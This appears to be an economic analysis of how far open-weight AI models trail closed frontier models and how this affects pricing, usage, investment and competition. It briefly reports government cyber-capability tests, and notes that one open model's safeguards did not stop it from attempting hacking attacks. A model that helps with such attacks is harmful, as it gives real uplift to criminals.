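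Running a model costs money even when downloading it is free. K3 writes long answers, and running a standard set of tests on it cost $2,437, only 29 percent less than on GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading model. DeepSeek's V4 Pro is far cheaper to run. AISI put the cost of one long simulated cyberattack at about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 on V4 Pro.

Running costs lower the effective baseline. In the earlier example based on Taylor's model, a company whose model is worth 18 dollars a day can charge 2 when the free model is worth 16. The example can be extended to include running costs. If customers pay 3 dollars a day to run the free model, its net worth to them is 13, and the company can charge 5. Upgrading from a model worth 14 to one worth 18 then raises the price the company can charge by 4 dollars instead of 2, so a free model that is expensive to run takes away less of the incentive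 to improve.

Most people can't run the best open models on their own computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year. In late November 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, which people can often run on their own machines, scored 20 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 47, and Claude Fable 5.2, the best public closed model, scored 65. A household that relies on its own computer therefore has a much lower baseline than a company that can rent a data center.

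### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the frontier on average since January. It scores models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. To measure the lag on a given day, Epoch finds the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available on that day.

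The estimate depends heavily on how Epoch defines "significantly". The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the test results. If the open model comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations, Epoch counts it as having caught up. If Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average gap would be six months.

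Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, while Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. On best estimates, K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind. But the margins of error extend several points on either side, so the gap can be shorter if a model counts as caught up once its score is plausibly tied with the earlier model's.

The gap looks longer when measured in points. Open models were 8 points behind on average, which Epoch compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

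Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Leading companies don't release everything they build, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. In November, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that labs couldn't train on most of the test, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models then fell slightly further behind on the added tests, and the cause may be similar.

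AISI measures only hacking ability. It gives each model 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. It also places models in simulated company networks, where they must carry out a long attack on their own. One network, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI then finds the closed model that performs about as well and compares release dates. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, matched a closed model four months older on the short tasks and one almost seven months older in the simulated network. These two results give the estimate of four to seven months. In AISI's internal tests of models from early to mid-2025, the gap was six to ten months.

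Other testers give different figures. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier overall. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch's Barry, reported a gap of six to seven months for Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3.

The most recent figures for the lag are shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a public closed model had reached the same score on another Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time.

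| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

A model's gap is shortest on the day it is released. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4, 2026 and 93 days behind on December 3, because no better open model had appeared in the meantime. Epoch's average includes such waiting periods, which is one reason it isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table. Raschka's method also ignores the margins of error that Epoch takes into account.

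Estimates of the gap range from about two months to eight and show different trends. AISI found a narrowing gap on hacking tasks, while Epoch's overall estimate was three months for the period from 2023 to October 2025 and four months in 2026. A fairly steady gap fits both the second and third views.

### Why the gap isn't only a matter of technology

Governments and companies can deliberately change the gap. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that the US Department of Commerce had tightened its rules on renting out computing power to Chinese firms. It also cited a Reuters report that Zhipu had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. The article suggests that Chinese models could fall nine months behind, but gives no measurement to support that figure.

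Leading developers can also make their models harder to copy through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to Taboga, Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train K3. If distillation works well, a hosted service meant only for use can become a baseline that others build on, even if no one publishes its weights.

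Taboga gives a reason to doubt that copying goes all the way. A model that imitates another learns what to do in the situations its teacher reaches, but not how to recover from its own mistakes. If it goes wrong with probability ε at each step, the chance of at least one mistake in T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

A 1 percent chance per step becomes about 10 percent over ten steps and 63 percent over a hundred. This could help explain why AISI found a longer gap in its simulated networks than on its short tasks. AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and a model can also stall there because it lacks a particular hacking skill.

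A leading developer can protect its lead over the free baseline without building a better model, by hiding its model's reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts. Anthropic described stronger defenses of this kind in October 2026. These measures fit the third view, because a company would be unlikely to take them unless its lead had some value, although Anthropic may also worry about copies that lack its safeguards.

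### The lead that nobody outside can see

All the estimates above compare models that people outside the companies can test, so they don't measure the gap between the best model a company has built and the best one it has released.

The table of models behind Epoch's index contains one well-documented case of a developer having a stronger model than it had released. It dates OpenAI's o3 to December 20, 2024, when the company announced it, and gives April 16, 2025 as the release date. DeepSeek published R1 between those dates, on January 20. By Raschka's measure, R1 was then 130 days behind the released frontier, but OpenAI already had o3, at least in a preliminary version. A comparison of released products alone would have left out o3 until April.

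If a company finishes a model h months before releasing it, and free models are g months behind the released frontier, the company's lead over the public baseline just before the release is about g + h. If g and h are both four months, the lead is eight months, twice the gap between released models. Rivals can't observe h, so hidden leads are a problem for the slow pace that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

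The public version of a released model can also do less than the developer's own copy. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes tested American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. In 41 tests built around real flaws in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the program, while the strongest closed models did so in about 20 on average. In "The Last Ones", a 32-step test, K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest American models reached step 28.5.

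K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting these attacks, whereas the public versions of the American models have theirs switched on. A criminal may therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger model that refuses. For dangerous uses, the public baseline may be higher than a comparison of raw ability suggests. This matters for any company that wants to justify weaker safeguards by citing what is already public.

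People's beliefs about the gap can also change faster than the gap itself. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the day after K3's launch, reported that American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. K3 had beaten the leading American models in a test of web-page coding. UK AISI and CAISI published their much less flattering results six days later. A government that acted on the headline would have hurried in response to a tie that didn't exist, at least in hacking. This supports the second view, that closeness drives the race, but only as an account of how governments might react.

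### Two releases and the stock market

Investors' reactions give some idea of whom they expected free models to hurt. Taboga compares their reactions in the days around DeepSeek's release of R1 and Moonshot's launch of K3.

R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning, and DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens (pieces of text), against $15 for o1-preview. DeepSeek reported training costs of about $5.6 million for the underlying model and $294,000 for a later stage that taught it to reason, while estimates for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B were around $170 million. DeepSeek's reported costs left out earlier research, and later analyses questioned its claims. K3 was much larger, and Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens for it, closer to American companies' prices.

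| Change in price | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu | no data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| OpenAI futures | no data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic futures | no data | −1.8% |

Taboga interprets the R1 episode as news about costs. If developers could build a strong model with far fewer chips, Nvidia would sell fewer of them. But cheaper training also lets more competitors in, which wouldn't make the race calmer, so the fall in Nvidia's share price fits the second view at least as well as the first.

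Investors learned nothing similar about costs from K3. Taboga suggests that they saw it as adding one more credible supplier at existing prices, which is worst for companies that sell similar products and little else. Zhipu had made the best open-weight model until then. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish strong models, but they have large other businesses, and their shares moved by less than 4 percent. The losses of Zhipu and MiniMax fit the first view, because a better free model reduced their expected earnings. The smaller falls for OpenAI and Anthropic fit the third view, in which companies further above the baseline keep more of their income.

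None of this shows that the releases caused the price changes. Both periods fell during earnings season, and the July 2026 period also coincided with a wider drop in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga reports raw price changes, without subtracting how much each share would normally have moved on such days, and warns that they can't even be treated as upper limits on the effect.

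The evidence for OpenAI and Anthropic is weaker still. Neither company had shares on a stock exchange, so Taboga uses futures contracts traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few trades may move the price. The table also has no January 2025 prices for Zhipu or MiniMax, so it doesn't show whether R1 would have hurt them as much as K3 did.

### Usage, revenue and chips

Sales after the releases are better evidence than a few days of trading. Taboga estimates weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends customers' requests to models from many companies.

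| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Closed models of the four leading US labs, trillion tokens | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Although free models took a large part of the market, the closed models processed almost forty times as much text in July 2026 as in January 2025. R1 doesn't seem to have been the turning point, because the leading labs' share hardly changed in the year after its release. Their share then collapsed in six months, before Moonshot had published K3's weights. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

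Shares of text and shares of spending can also differ widely. A study of use from May to September 2025, which Taboga cites, found average prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. At those prices, a 23 percent share of the text in July 2026 would still have been about 70 percent of the spending. This estimate is rough because prices have changed and the remaining 77 percent includes some closed models from other companies. Switching models is also unusually easy for OpenRouter's customers, and many large companies buy directly from the labs.

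Company revenue points the same way. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion in August 2026. Taboga puts Moonshot's at about $300 million in June, less than 1/200 of that, although the launch of K3 a few weeks later brought Moonshot close to Anthropic's best models on several tests. Customers evidently pay for more than test performance. If they are paying for extra capability, this favours the third view, but reliability, habit and good coding tools could explain the revenue gap without any race in capability.

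Spending on chips didn't fall either. Nvidia's revenue was $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 and $82 billion a year later. Investors who sold its shares in January 2025 had feared that cheaper models would need fewer chips, but people used so much more AI that demand rose, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. The rise in demand doesn't show that the race for the frontier sped up, because free models run on Nvidia's chips too. Nvidia could have sold as much if every customer had switched to DeepSeek, and it might have sold even more if R1 had never appeared.

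### Did closed models get cheaper?

If a free model takes away customers, its closed competitors should have to charge less. The preprint *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracks the prices companies charged for their models from 2020 to March 2026. The price of the cheapest class of models fell by half about every 13 months and that of the middle class about every 19 months, while the price of the most expensive class showed no steady decline. This is the pattern the third view predicts, with low prices near the baseline and high prices for capabilities that free models lack.

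Part of that result comes from how Du defines the top class, as models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens. A leading model whose price falls to $5 or less drops out of the class, so the average can stay high even while individual companies cut prices. OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $5 for the stronger GPT-4o in May 2024.

Du also estimates that prices began to fall faster in May 2024, when DeepSeek offered its V2 model for $0.14. GPT-4o came out the same month, so a free model wasn't the only new source of pressure on prices. The statistical test is also less convincing than it looks, because Du searched for the date with the strongest break and then tested it as if it had been fixed in advance.

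R1 is a clearer case. It was priced 96 percent below o1, and Du's figure for the price of a typical reasoning model fell from $15 to $0.55 in the first quarter of 2025, then returned to $10 in the next. Closed companies thus kept charging high prices for new reasoning models even though a capable free one was available. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 and Claude Fable 5 cost $10, less than o1-preview had cost but more than the $2.50 GPT-4o cost when R1 was released.

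Some of the hardest price competition was among suppliers of open models. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax cut their prices again in October 2026, in the same week that Nvidia and the American company Reflection released open models for business customers. Companies at the baseline were reducing each other's income, while the leading developers seem to have felt less of this pressure.

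### Faster launches

Leading companies might also respond by releasing better models sooner. A few days after K3's launch, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which immediately ranked first on the Intelligence Index. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast, efficient model, around the same time.

Anthropic can't have built Opus 5 in response, because training a model of that size takes far longer than a few days. At most it could have chosen an earlier release date. Some commentators think American labs hold finished models in reserve for such moments, but Taboga notes that no public evidence confirms this. Anthropic's ordinary schedule is a simpler explanation. Epoch's table lists releases of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, 4.6 in February 2026 and 4.7 in April. Opus 4.8 was already on sale when K3 appeared. A new Opus in late July fits a pace of about one every two months.

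If Anthropic did bring the date forward, this would matter most for the second view. A company that releases a finished model a month early to answer a rival has a month less to test it. Release dates can't show whether testing was cut short, since a company can finish its tests early and wait for a good moment to release. A better measure would be the testing time of models released before a strong free model, compared with that of models released after it.

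### American companies publish weights too

After R1, several American companies published their own models. OpenAI released its GPT-OSS models in August 2025, Google continued its Gemma series, and Nvidia published the Nemotron models, in some cases with the training data and recipes. Amazon followed with Ergo on December 1, 2026.

These releases raised the public baseline less than their number suggests. OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS model scored 140.8 on Epoch's index, while GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later and kept closed, scored 150.0. Eleven days before GPT-OSS, Alibaba had published a Qwen model that scored 145.8, so OpenAI probably didn't improve on the best free model, although the margins of error overlap. GPT-OSS was still useful to people with modest hardware. Ergo was also behind when Amazon released it, trailing K3.1 Pro by about three months.

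A company that publishes a weaker model than the one it sells gives up little income, and it may win over developers who later pay for its other services. Taboga compares this with the 1990s, when free software such as Linux spread and companies such as Microsoft eventually made money from running and supporting it. In July 2026, most American AI labs signed an open letter warning against blanket bans on open weights. Companies that expected free models to destroy their business would more likely have asked for such bans, so both facts favour the third view. But the letter may also reflect the interests of signatories such as Nvidia, which sells chips to everyone, and some labs may want to avoid a fight with developers who use free models.

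### Has anyone dropped out?

The best evidence for the first view would be a developer that stopped building frontier models because a free one was good enough. Such cases are hard to observe because, in Taylor's model, a rising baseline deters newcomers before it stops established companies, and a company that never starts has no project to cancel. A frontier race with few participants could therefore mean that free models kept others out, or only that training costs too much for most companies.

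Some customers have switched to free models. Lindy, a start-up, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Lindy buys AI models and wasn't developing its own, so its switch reduces Anthropic's income without removing a competitor from the race.

Zhipu lost a third of its market value in three days but had still released GLM-5.3 by late August. It must have begun most of that work before its shares fell, so the release doesn't show how the company will invest in future. A lower share price makes raising money more expensive, which could slow its next models, but the chip shortage Reuters described would explain a slowdown equally well.

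New companies have meanwhile entered at a lower level. Reflection publishes models for businesses, and Thinking Machines Lab's open-weight Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 on the Intelligence Index, level with Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B and far below the frontier. These companies may be evidence for a mild form of the first view, that free models draw developers toward useful small systems and away from an expensive race. They may equally be building up money and experience before they try for the frontier.

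Du's market-share figures show more competition overall. The usual measure of concentration sums the squares of the companies' percentage shares, so a single seller gives 10,000 and four equal sellers give 2,500. For AI models sold by the token, this measure fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 percent and DeepSeek reached 13 percent within 18 months of entering. More sellers make the second view more plausible, but they aren't all racing for the frontier. DeepSeek won much of its share with low prices, which a company can do while several months behind the frontier.
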